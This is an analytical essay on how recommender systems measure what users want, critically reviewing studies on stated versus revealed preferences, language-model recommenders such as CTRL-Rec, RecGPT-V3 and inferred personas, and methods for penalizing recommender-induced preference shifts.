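Following, reposting and liking all fit the values people state, but replying does not. This counts against the idea that quick, automatic behaviour is the main problem, because writing a reply takes more thought than pressing "like". A more likely explanation is that people reply in order to disagree. If so, a ranking formula that treats replies as strong approval will show them more posts they disagree with. The notification model also counted replies as strong evidence of value, which looks doubtful for the timeline if Epstein and colleagues are right.

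The evidence on replies is thin, though, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 recorded actions by 149 people were replies. Life values are also a rough guide to what people want in a feed, since someone who cares deeply about nature may use X only for football.

### Eight posts, one minute and ten coins

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured both the stated and revealed preferences of the same young Americans, aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The feed included contrasting types of posts, such as those from reliable and unreliable news sources, fact-checks and conspiracy theories, and partisan and science posts. Participants then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among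 them, giving more to the kinds they wanted in their ideal feed.

Participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts, but did not engage with them significantly more. Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality content after giving that kind of content at most one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the attention check and used social media for news, 34 had a gap. The researchers excluded the other four because they wanted to interview people about the gap, so the final sample, 20 of the 34, can't show how common the gap is.

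Even 34 out of 38 probably overstates the inconsistency. Splitting ten coins as evenly as possible among eight posts leaves six of them with one coin each. If the rule applied to each type of post separately, as the description suggests, a person who liked everything equally and clicked on everything would count as inconsistent. Participants could also react to every post, while a coin spent on one post was lost to the others. Someone could enjoy a silly partisan meme, like it, and still spend their coins on science. Because participants reacted against a countdown, the experiment shows how people behave in a hurry. This is realistic for a feed, but it makes the contrast between reactions and coins as sharp as possible.

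When the researchers asked about the gap, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said that controversy attracts engagement, that companies earn money from it, and that the most opinionated users are the most active and so have the most influence on the ranking. One recalled liking a single conspiracy post and then getting a flood of them. These explanations are plausible for real feeds, but they can't explain what happened in the experiment, which used no algorithm. The participants themselves reacted to the low-quality posts in a fixed list of eight.

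Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people for an hour each and had them build an ideal news feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The participants' feeds resembled a feed sorted by total engagement less than random feeds did. They were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed, and Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that stated preferences needn't create echo chambers. This is weak evidence against the result from Twitter, because the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts and the participants were choosing for someone else.

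Four of the 20 participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a company would. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. A person's stated preference for accuracy is of limited use if they have to recognize accurate posts themselves.

### Are the answers only aspirations?

People can ask for fact-checks and science in a survey without having to read them, and they may describe the person they would like to be or the one they think the researcher will approve of. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over answers for this reason. In the interviews, only five of the 20 participants named entertainment as a value for an ideal feed, whereas 49% of the people in the Twitter audit gave it as their main reason for using Twitter. The two groups answered different questions, but one would expect this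 contrast if people describe an ideal feed by what they think they should read rather than what they will read.

To guard against this, Kim and colleagues never labelled posts as "divisive" or "low-quality", and they used invented people so that participants wouldn't have to defend their own habits. Using invented people may have backfired. People who watch cartoons in the evening may still choose documentaries for a stranger, because they are now judging what someone ought to see.

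The Twitter answers are harder to dismiss as attempts to look good. Participants who wanted to seem fair-minded would have rejected attacks on their opponents, but most of these attacks were accepted. Participants also said they wanted more than half of the political tweets the algorithm selected. And they were judging particular tweets, which leaves less room for aspiration than describing an ideal feed.

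Kim and colleagues concede that people's true preferences may be impossible to know, but argue that answers given with time to reflect come closer to them than reactions do. This is mostly right if the goal is the user's considered preference, because answering usually involves some thought, while a click under time pressure may involve none. The fact that answers predict clicks badly doesn't count against them, since the question is whether clicks are a good guide to what users want.

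But if this were the only defence, no evidence could ever count against users' answers. An aspiration is worth serving if people are later glad of the result. Someone who asks for more science had a considered preference for it if they are pleased with it a month later, but not if they scroll past every article, or at least not a strong one. The experiment by Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman comes closest to such a test, and people in it largely kept to the news they had said they preferred. Nobody in these studies went back to ask people whether they were glad to have seen individual posts.

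Milli and colleagues don't propose discarding engagement data. Platforms have far more of it than any other kind, and it usually agrees with users' survey answers. In the Twitter data, the two differed mainly over politics, so a platform would gain most from asking users about political content.

### Chronological feeds in a briefing and a poll

In 2026, Australia considered making platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. In September the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He said such feeds fill up with companies, brands and publishers. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that legislators want less engagement, and that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for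 it.

The first reply addresses only the part of the claim about engagement. Lower engagement doesn't show that users are worse off, but lower satisfaction would be some evidence that they are. Mosseri's point about publishers also fits the Twitter audit, where news outlets dominated the chronological timelines.

In contrast, a poll from around the same time, reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, found that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, while the heaviest users lean towards the algorithm by 44% to 38%. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age, and suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. The poll can't establish that adaptation is the cause, because people who like what the algorithm gives them may use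 social media more, and a difference in age between heavy and light users could produce the same pattern.

The two claims can both be true, partly because the poll and the survey may weight people differently. A poll gives everyone equal weight, while a survey shown in a random share of sessions gives more weight to people who open the app often. If the heaviest users are 20% of people but account for 60% of sessions, YouGov's figures imply that chronological feeds lead by 20 points when each person counts equally, but by only 7 points when each session counts equally.

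Mosseri's claim and the poll are also about different things. His claim is about people's experience of a chronological Instagram, which is the right kind of evidence, but to weigh it we would need to know what Instagram asked, whether it assigned the feed at random, and how long people had used it. The length of use matters because someone who follows 900 accounts and relies on the ranking to hide most of them will have a bad first week without it, but might have a better second month after unfollowing half. The poll is about feeds in the abstract. Many respondents may never have compared a chronological feed with a ranked one, and some may just dislike the word "algorithm".

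The Twitter audit partly avoids both problems, because people judged actual tweets from both timelines in shuffled order. They wanted 65% of the algorithm's tweets and 63% of the chronological ones, which supports neither a sharp drop in satisfaction nor a strong preference for chronological order. But the audit covered a different platform, and people judged tweets one at a time, which misses some advantages of a chronological feed as a whole, such as reaching the point where one has seen everything new.

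In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed online safety laws that include a feature letting users choose whether to have an algorithm. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the campaigners behind the feature now want the same in Britain. Millions of people will be able to try both feeds, and the number who switch back after a few months would be better evidence than the briefing or the poll. That number will still depend on the default, since many people never change a setting. A platform could measure the effect of the default by prompting a random half of its users to pick a feed and leaving the other half with the one they have.

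## Language models that read or infer what users want

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let people say what they would like to see, whereas a switch that turns ranking off only lets them reject what an algorithm picks. This works because the models can estimate whether a particular film or post fits a request like "funny, but not mean". Companies also use them to guess, without any request, what someone was looking for when they watched or bought something. These guesses are still based on behaviour rather than a stated preference, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how that behaviour relates to what the person wants.

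### Adding a request to the ranking formula

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, keep the usual ranking formula and add one term to it. (Micah Carroll and Smitha Milli, two of the team, also worked on the audit of Twitter's timeline.) For a user $u$, an item $i$ and a request $r$,

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \text{score}_{\text{base}}(u,i) + w\,v(u,i,r).$$

The base score is the ordinary weighted sum of predicted engagement. The new term $v$ estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request, and $w$ determines how much the request counts.

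The simplest way to get $v$ is to ask a language model about every item. But if a thousand people make requests of a catalogue with ten million items, that takes ten billion judgements. Carroll and colleagues instead collect a limited number of judgements in advance and train a small model to imitate them:

1. One language model invents requests that users of the film site MovieLens might make. They range from "need something short" to aspirational ones, such as asking for help in developing a taste for some kind of film.
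2. A second language model rates how well randomly chosen films fit each request. The team collected 220,000 such examples.
3. The small model learns to turn each request into one list of numbers and each film into another, so that the dot product of the two lists comes close to the rating.

The system can calculate the films' lists ahead of time, so a new request needs only one run of the small model and a quick comparison with every film. The team estimates that this is at least 100 million times more efficient for a thousand requests and ten million items. The request can also influence which items the system considers. A language model that only reorders 500 preselected videos can't help someone who wants long history documentaries if the 500 include none.

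In their experiments, they combined an item's rank on each measure instead of its scores, and set $w$ to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, as their description suggests, past ratings get a weight of only 0.005. Even that small weight matters in a catalogue of 87,000 films. Suppose one film ranks 10th for the request and 40,000th by the user's past ratings, and another ranks 100th and 1,000th. Their combined ranks are about 210 and 104.5, so the second film is placed above the first. Past ratings therefore mostly decide among films that fit the request fairly well.

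The team first tested whether requests could turn one user's recommendations into another's. A language model simulated the user and made up to three requests, adjusting each based on the results of the last. Filters for genre and decade alone closed much of the gap. Adding requests reduced the remaining gap by about 30% for pairs of users with similar recommendations and by up to 45% for pairs with less similar ones.

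They then asked 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, to spend eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations with filters alone and eight minutes with both filters and written requests.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to control (1–7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Easy to express preferences (1–7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfied with recommendations (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort (1–7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
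| Films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" clicks were not statistically significant. The paper concludes that requests don't reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate reduction. The share of "Interested" clicks may be slightly higher only because people saw fewer films they had already watched. If nobody marked a film as both watched and interesting, people were interested in about 17% of the unseen films in both versions.

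The improvement in how well people could express themselves is large enough to be convincing even in a small study. The result for satisfaction is less convincing because participants could see which version had the new feature, some were personal contacts of the researchers, and they rated their satisfaction before watching any of the films. One participant wanted a film about food that would help explain an anthropological problem, and could only tell whether the system had found a good one after watching it.

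CTRL-Rec ranks films directly by what the user says they want, so the stated want is part of its objective. To link that want to the data, it assumes that a language model judges how well a film fits a request as the user would. Language models wrote all the requests in the training data and gave all the ratings, so the 19 participants provide the only check on this assumption, and it is indirect. Researchers could easily test the assumption directly by asking people to write requests and rate how well films fit them.

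### When an instruction and a click disagree

Platforms accepted simpler instructions long before they could interpret written requests. In October 2022 Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Pressing one temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of the post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Because presses are much rarer than likes, which provide billions of examples, Meta (2022) trained a model to predict people's preferences from the presses and combined it with the thousands of existing signals.

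There is little sign that such buttons gave people much control. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use them, and a Mozilla investigation that found YouTube's controls often didn't work. That is weaker evidence about Facebook's buttons, but on both sites the system has to guess what a person wants less of. Someone who presses "Show less" on a post about their football team's defeat may want less football, less of that journalist, or just nothing more about that match.

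On Threads, Meta's rival to X, users can tell the recommender what they want by writing "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by their request. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) suggests asking for more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a TV show one hasn't caught up on. The effect lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That is long enough for a basketball game, but someone trying to give up gambling would have to repeat the request publicly every three days.

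Facebook followed in October 2026 with a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). If Facebook combines these instructions with its other signals, as it did with the buttons, it has to decide what to do when users' later behaviour contradicts what they asked for.

Suppose a user asks for less celebrity gossip and more woodworking. Gossip has a base score of 0.8 and woodworking 0.4. Woodworking fits the request perfectly ($v = 1$) and gossip not at all ($v = 0$). With $w = 0.5$, woodworking now scores 0.9 and gossip 0.8. Over the next week, the user opens most of the gossip that still appears, and its base score rises to 1.0. Gossip then ranks first again, although the user never withdrew the request.

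When a user asks for less gossip but keeps clicking on it, they may have changed their mind, or they may be acting on the impulse the request was meant to guard against. A weighted sum of the request and the clicks treats both cases alike. It would make more sense to use the request to interpret the clicks. The user has told the platform that their clicks on gossip are poor evidence of what they want, so those clicks should count for less than other people's. After enough such clicks, the platform could ask whether the user still wants less gossip. For a request like "never show me war films", it could remove the films, since no weighted sum can guarantee that they never appear.

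The choice of $w$ matters just as much. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights by testing different values on random groups of users, though they suggest that users could set this one. If a company judges the tests by time spent in the app, it will increase $w$ only until following users' instructions reduces that time. The instructions would then have the least effect on content that holds users' attention against their wishes, which is where users most need them.

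Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also personalized posts and advertisements partly by what people discuss with its AI features, according to Meta (2025). These conversations can reveal a person's goals more clearly than clicks do, but people aren't addressing their feed when they have them. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get out of debt, for example, wants advice and may not want a feed full of loan advertisements.

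### Written profiles on a video platform

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, infer users' interests from viewing history alone. A language model reads the titles of videos someone has watched and writes a "persona", a short list of their interests. For each interest, it also suggests three related topics that might be new to them. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, tested the system on an unnamed video platform with billions of users.

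Grouping video titles by similarity works better than listing them in chronological order. For one viewer, a model's output was "bengali tv shows" when the titles were in chronological order, but it included the names of four particular series when the titles were first sorted into clusters of similar videos.

Running a large model for billions of people would be too slow and expensive, so the team trained a small one to imitate it. The large model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote personas for tens of thousands of users in several steps, and the small model learned to produce similar text in one step. The training raised the rate at which the small model followed the required format from 0.07% to 99%. The platform generates each persona in the background and stores it for the user's next visit.

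On each request, the system randomly picks one established interest and one new topic from the persona, and looks for videos that match both the topic and the user's usual tastes. The system uses the persona only to find candidates, which the feed then ranks alongside all other videos as it did before. The small model learns from the larger model's text. The user's judgement enters in two places. The team trained the model only on videos that the platform had classified as highly satisfying, and the system leaves out videos the user has complained about.

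In a live test of more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about a second and a half a day. Most of the gain in satisfied watch time came from people who use the platform less. Their histories are sparse, so a language model's general knowledge helps more.

Videos from the new topics reached users 41% less often than videos from established interests, but users who saw them were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking undervalues new topics, but selection could also explain it. If two sets of videos are equally good and the ranking shows the best 100 from one and only the best 59 from the other, the 59 will be better on average.

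The team also surveyed thousands of American users. Each saw three videos they remembered watching and the interest the model had written to describe that group. More than 80% said the description matched the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. In a second survey, 57% preferred the model's descriptions to topics from an existing database, and another 20% rated the two equal.

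The gap between 80% and 71% is small but interesting, because a label can accurately summarize what someone watched without being something they want. The platform could use answers to the second question to remove unwanted interests from the persona. The surveys are only indirect evidence about the live test, though, because they used clusters of videos with similar subjects. The live test used clusters of videos that look and sound alike, which had produced worse descriptions in the team's comparison.

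### Inferred intent on Taobao

The Chinese shopping platform Taobao uses a language model to reason about why someone is shopping. Its system, *RecGPT-V3*, recommends products on a home page with hundreds of millions of daily users. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) criticizes ordinary recommenders for learning which products appear together in people's histories without inferring the intent behind them.

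The system first condenses each user's history into short notes, which it updates every two months. For example, a note on infant care may change from products for the first six months to products for the next six. A language model then combines the notes with recent clicks to infer what the user needs, and produces descriptions of suitable products and codes for groups of similar products. Other models find and rank matching products.

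Writing out this reasoning takes well over 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too slow for a shopping app. The team therefore trained the model to replace the text with at most ten special tokens that have no fixed meaning in ordinary language, an approach called "latent intent reasoning". The model also learns to reconstruct the original text from these tokens, so it can still produce a readable explanation on demand. In a speed test with 1,000 cases, the change cut the total time from 1,020 seconds to 295.

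Training has two main stages. The model first imitates the reasoning of a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It then tries out different outputs and receives a reward for each. If $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$ are the 100 highest click scores that Taobao's own ranking model gives to the products an output retrieves, the main reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} s_k.$$

An output gets this reward only if it is varied enough, meets a length requirement, and passes a quality check by a model trained on human preferences. Among outputs that meet these standards, an inferred intent is better if it leads to products that people are more likely to click.

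Suppose someone has been looking at badminton equipment and may want either to repair an old racket cheaply or to buy an expensive new one. If repair supplies have an average click score of 0.05 and new rackets 0.07, training favours the inference that the person wants a new racket, whether or not they do. The inferred intent therefore serves to increase predicted clicks, although the system's stated purpose in the report is to "faithfully understand and serve what every user truly needs".

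It does predict behaviour well. The team measured how often the model's top 30 predictions contained the product categories people went on to click. The rate rose from 0.305 without reasoning to 0.346 with the latent tokens and 0.369 after the reward stage. In live tests, the new version also beat the previous one on all reported measures:

| | Product recommendations | Whole feed |
|---|---|---|
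| Click-through rate | +0.98% | +1.00% |
| Visits to product pages | +3.08% | +1.28% |
| Purchases | +3.10% | +1.97% |
| Total value of purchases | +7.51% | +3.97% |

Purchases are better evidence of what people want than clicks, since they cost money and usually take more thought. But the total value of purchases rose faster than their number, so the average purchase became about 4% more expensive in the product recommendations and 2% in the whole feed. People may have found better products, or the system may have led them to more expensive ones. The reported measures don't include returns, complaints or buyers' satisfaction a month later, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

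### Guessing beliefs from browsing

Language models can also draw much broader conclusions from shopping data. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues at JPMorganChase (2026) try to infer people's beliefs, goals and personality from how they browse Amazon. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for our ability to attribute thoughts to others. The researchers call their method inverse because it works backward from actions to the thoughts behind them.

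For each action a user takes, a language model reconstructs what else was on the page, because a choice is more informative when the alternatives are known. It then generates beliefs that would explain the choice. When one shopper picked "Cashmere Vanilla (Tassel Ceramic)" from eight versions of an air freshener, the model inferred that they value "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". The system collects hundreds or thousands of these statements about each person, keeps up to 50 varied ones, and turns them into a persona. It prompts Claude Opus 4.6, without additional training, and costs about $79 per person.

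The data include real interviews and questionnaires, so the team could compare the inferred personas with what people said about themselves. In the first test, a language model was given different descriptions of a shopper and predicted the shopper's exact next action.

| Description of the shopper | Correct with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Correct with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 19.1% |
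| From interviews and questionnaires | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Inferred from browsing | 11.8% | 25.7% |

The paper's text says that both kinds of description helped Claude Opus 4.6 predict actions, but its table shows that the interview-based ones made the predictions slightly worse. The success of the inferred personas is therefore poor evidence that they capture what people want. They contain details of how each person browsed, which help predict more browsing. They may also contain details of the test sessions, since the researchers mention setting sessions aside only for a later test.

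In that later test, the system predicted which product categories 27 people would shop for in sessions it had not seen. At least one of its first three guesses was right for every person. Guessing the most popular categories achieved this for 24 of the 27. On a measure that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed categories, using the personas did no better than asking the same language model to reason step by step about the raw data.

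The team built a prototype banking app that uses a persona inferred from someone's shopping to decide which financial tools and offers to display. Nobody has tested whether customers are better off with it, and the personas are not yet an objective or a feature in a working recommender. Mistakes are also more serious in banking, because a wrong guess about an air freshener purchase could influence which credit card someone sees first.

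### Plausible stories and missing answers

The test of personality was the hardest, because it compared the inferences with something other than behaviour. Chen and colleagues estimated five standard traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, for 46 people on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| One persona, read directly | 0.945 |
| Seven competing personas combined | 0.762 |
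| Published population averages for everyone | 0.836 |
| The group's own averages for everyone | 0.662 |

A single persona did worse than assuming everyone is average. Its estimates also barely correlated with people's real scores (−0.008, or −0.103 when the model answered a personality questionnaire in the person's role). Chen and colleagues attribute this to stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert.

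They reduce the problem by having the model write seven personas that could all explain the same behaviour and consider whether the opposite trait would also fit. They then combine the estimates and move them towards the population averages where evidence is weak. This improved the correlation to 0.103, but the margin of error still includes zero. Some of the reduction in error probably comes from the population averages rather than from any knowledge of the person. Predicting the group's averages for everyone, without using the browsing data, would have done better.

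The combined personas did better at guessing how people answered 12 questions about shopping, such as whether they do a lot of research before buying. Their average error was 0.94 on a five-point scale, which Chen and colleagues express as 76.6% accuracy, compared with about 72% for a single persona. These percentages make the guesses sound better than they are, because answering 3 to every question would score at least 50%.

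A language model's written explanation of what a user wants sounds equally convincing when it is wrong. Suppose someone looks at walking frames and grab rails. They may have trouble walking, care for an elderly parent, or be furnishing a clinic. If 70% of such shoppers are carers, a model that always names the most typical reason is wrong about the other 30%. Kleinberg et al. argued that inferring wants from behaviour requires a theory of how wants lead to behaviour. A language model provides one, but nobody has written it down or checked it, and it consists largely of what is typical in the model's training text.

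Most of the available checks compare the model's account of what a user wants with the same behaviour it was inferred from. Taobao's annotators reviewed 2,514 of the patterns in the system's notes and judged 83% of them correct, but they could only check whether a pattern fitted the purchases and clicks, not why the person had made them. Reading the model's explanations doesn't show whether the account is right either. RecGPT-V3 reconstructs an explanation from the user's history and its own final answer as well as the ten tokens, so it could write a sensible justification even if the tokens had played little part in that answer. The model is also rewarded for clicks after it has learned to connect the tokens with text, which may weaken that connection.

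When Wang and colleagues asked people why they were dissatisfied with their personas, they found four common errors: leaving out main interests, reading too much into a few videos, listing outdated interests and repeating the same interest. They plan to let people correct their personas, which would help with all four. They would learn even more by asking people what they want before showing them a persona, and by showing some of them a persona written for someone else. If strangers' personas got almost the same ratings as people's own, the descriptions would be too general for a platform to learn much from them.

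### Users who choose their clicks carefully

Someone may skip a video they would enjoy because they know that one click will bring ten more like it. All the methods described so far overlook this, because they assume that people act without thinking about the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* examines when such restraint is worthwhile, and cites two empirical studies as evidence that people do behave strategically.

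The paper's listener wants calm music for work, but the platform gains more from playing a distracting singer. Suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to the listener and the singer is worth 8, but the singer keeps them listening twice as long. Most other users actually prefer the singer, so the platform recommends the singer first. The listener can correct this by refusing, which shows that they want calm music, but they lose the value of 8 they would have got from hearing the singer.

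Over five recommendations, a user who always accepts gets 5 × 8 = 40. One who refuses the first and gets calm music from then on has 4 × 10 = 40. Refusing therefore pays only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, if the better item is worth $r_b$ and the tempting one $r_a$, the user must plan over a horizon of more than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

recommendations. The paper calls this minimum the burden of alignment. (Strictly, its users don't stop counting at a fixed point but give each later recommendation a little less weight, which leads to the same formula.) If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look more than 10 recommendations ahead, and if 5, only 2. Users with shorter horizons accept the singer every time, and the platform has no reason to change.

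A small, costly signal, such as an extra click on a button to show disinterest, reduces the burden. The user can now identify themselves by paying a cost $c$ instead of giving up the singer completely. They do still have to refuse often enough that the singer isn't the better choice for the platform. Since the singer holds them twice as long, they can accept at most half the time. With a cost of 1, the first recommendation brings them 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 on average instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. If $\rho$ is the length of engagement with the better item divided by the length with the tempting one, the new horizon is

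$$\frac{r_b - (\rho\, r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}.$$

This formula applies if the cost is smaller than $\rho r_a$. The signal helps less when the tempting item is more engaging, because $\rho$ is then smaller. If the singer held the user ten times as long, even a button that cost 0.1 would reduce the horizon only from 5 to 4.65.

A written request is a signal of this kind, and it can carry far more information than a button press. But in this model a signal has no effect on its own. If the user presses the button and then accepts the singer every time, a platform that maximizes engagement will keep playing the singer, because that still gets more engagement even when the user's wishes are clear. CTRL-Rec gives the request its own weight in the score, so users don't have to refuse things they like for the request to have an effect.

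The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform understands their strategy perfectly. Real platforms don't understand users' strategies perfectly, so strategic clicks can mislead them. A system that writes personas might conclude from the refusals that this user dislikes the singer, and stop recommending the singer on Saturday evenings too, even though the user would very much like to hear the singer then.

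## When the recommender changes what users want

The methods described so far mostly assume that what a user wants is already there for the system to find, as with the listener who turns down the singer and wants calm music throughout. But people also acquire tastes, partly from what a feed shows them. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. When such shifts are possible, even a perfect measure of desire is not enough, because a system can raise future satisfaction either by finding what people want or by changing them until they want what is easy to supply.

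### One user, two sets of ratings

Suppose a user rates A at 6 and C at 2, and every rating they give is their considered judgement and free of error. If the platform shows them A for two periods, their ratings stay the same. If it shows them C heavily in the first period, they rate C at 9 in the second and still rate A at 6.

| | By the earlier ratings | By the ratings at the time | By the later ratings |
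|---|---|---|---|
| A in both periods | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C in both periods | 4 | 11 | 18 |

C wasted the user's time if we judge by the earlier ratings, but the platform was right to persist if we judge by the later ones. If we score each period by the ratings at the time, A leads narrowly, but only because the example stops after two periods. Over three, A totals 18 and C totals 2 + 9 + 9 = 20. C scores 4 less than A in the first period and 3 more in every later one, so a system that plans far enough ahead will always prefer C.

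Better surveys can't settle which column to use, because the table contains no measurement error. The numbers also don't show whether the shift was good. Even with identical ratings, most people would call the change education if C stands for string quartets and manipulation if it stands for conspiracy videos.

### Predicting a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform should predict how a new ranking would change its users before releasing it. Their model represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x$, so that the item's value to the user is the dot product $x \cdot u_t$. The platform can't observe $u_t$, only which items it offered and which one the user picked. To link these choices to preferences, the researchers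 assume that a user picks an item with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}$, where $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks the best match.

A neural network takes a user's past offers and choices and estimates the user's next preferences. The choice rule turns those preferences into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit what people picked. The company can then run the model forward under an untested ranking. The ranking produces an offer, the model simulates a choice, and both are added to the history as if they had happened. The process then repeats. Many such runs show where the tastes of a whole population would end up.

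"Preferences" here means whatever drives a user's next choice. Of the four meanings of "want", this is closest to the momentary urge. The paper acknowledges that this definition leaves out long-term preferences.

The company also has to decide which shifts in preferences are worrying. The researchers choose two reference points they consider fairly safe and treat distance from them as a warning sign, without trying to define a bad shift. One is the user's initial preferences, a crude baseline because people's preferences change anyway. The other is how the user's tastes would ideally develop if the user could see and take in everything on offer. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers substitute the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

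The distance is how much better the chosen items suit the user's actual preferences than the safe ones:

$$D = \sum_t E\,[\,x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\,]$$

In the example, C is worth 9 to the user after the shift but only 2 by the initial ratings, so that period adds 7 to the distance. Subtracting a share of each distance from the objective amounts to moving weight from the user's current preferences to the two baselines. At each step, the system therefore tries to maximize

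$$E\,[\,x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}\,],$$

where $u_0$ stands for the initial preferences and the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. With both at 1, as in the experiments, A scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 in the second period and C scores 9 + 2 + 2 = 13, provided that a random feed would have left the user's tastes alone. If a random feed would also have brought the user to rate C at 8, C scores 9 + 2 + 8 = 19 and wins. The penalty therefore leaves some room for tastes to develop.

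### What the simulations found

The researchers tested this on simulated users because estimates can't be checked against a real person's true preferences. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and most users started near the same point. The simulation followed an economic theory of chosen preferences, so users gradually adopted tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy. In some parts of the circle, users also chose more consistently, which lets a recommender get more value from them. For example, if a user is offered two items with matches of 0.9 and 0.1, they pick the better one 69% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 4$, which raises the average value from 0.65 to 0.87.

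The team compared a myopic ranking, which looks only one choice ahead, with a far-sighted one optimized for total engagement over time through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The table shows how valuable the recommendations were when judged by each set of preferences.

| | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic with penalty | Far-sighted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
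| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted ranking got the most engagement and moved users into one region of the circle, far from where they had started. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations were worth nothing. The myopic ranking moved users in the same direction but less strongly, so looking only one step ahead does not guarantee that tastes won't shift.

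The penalty more than doubled the far-sighted ranking's sum, but the ranking was trained to maximize that sum. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as slight, though most companies would disagree. With the penalty, the recommendations matched users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), which suggests that the system was partly serving tastes they no longer had.

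Those figures come from a system that was given the exact rules for how the simulated users change. The more useful test used the learned model instead. A far-sighted ranking trained on that model scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it when tested on the simulated users themselves, so records of offers and choices were enough to make the penalty work. However, the model predicted a score of 7.17 for the unpenalized ranking, about twice the true figure. It also predicted that users with random-feed preferences would value that ranking's recommendations at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. A company could probably rely on such a model to compare two rankings, but not to certify that one of them is harmless.

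The team deliberately simulated a world in which a recommender benefits from manipulating users, and real platforms may differ. The method's choice rule also exposes it to the inversion problem. If people pick some items on impulse, the model records the impulse as a preference. In the simulations, a moderately wrong choice rule did little damage, and the error could be detected because it made predictions of choices worse. Prediction can't reveal the error when two accounts of the user predict the same choices, as they did for the reader who opens 60% of the gossip.

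### Evidence from real feeds

No platform is known to have used the penalty, but two large experiments bear on its premises. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian app similar to TikTok, which replaced the personalized feeds of 2 million randomly chosen users with random content and left those of another 6 million unchanged. Over a month, time on the app fell by 35%, and views of "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts aimed mainly at the country's Muslim minority, fell by 27%. But users became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and a survey found no difference in political attitudes. Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed and that people seek out what they like even when the feed stops supplying it.

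This is reassuring about how quickly a feed can change people, but it complicates the random baseline. The users most affected reported spending more time on other apps, many of which presumably personalize their own feeds, so recommenders could still shape their tastes. The experiment also removed the algorithm from people who had already used it, so it can show that their tastes lasted a month without the personalized feed, but not where those tastes came from.

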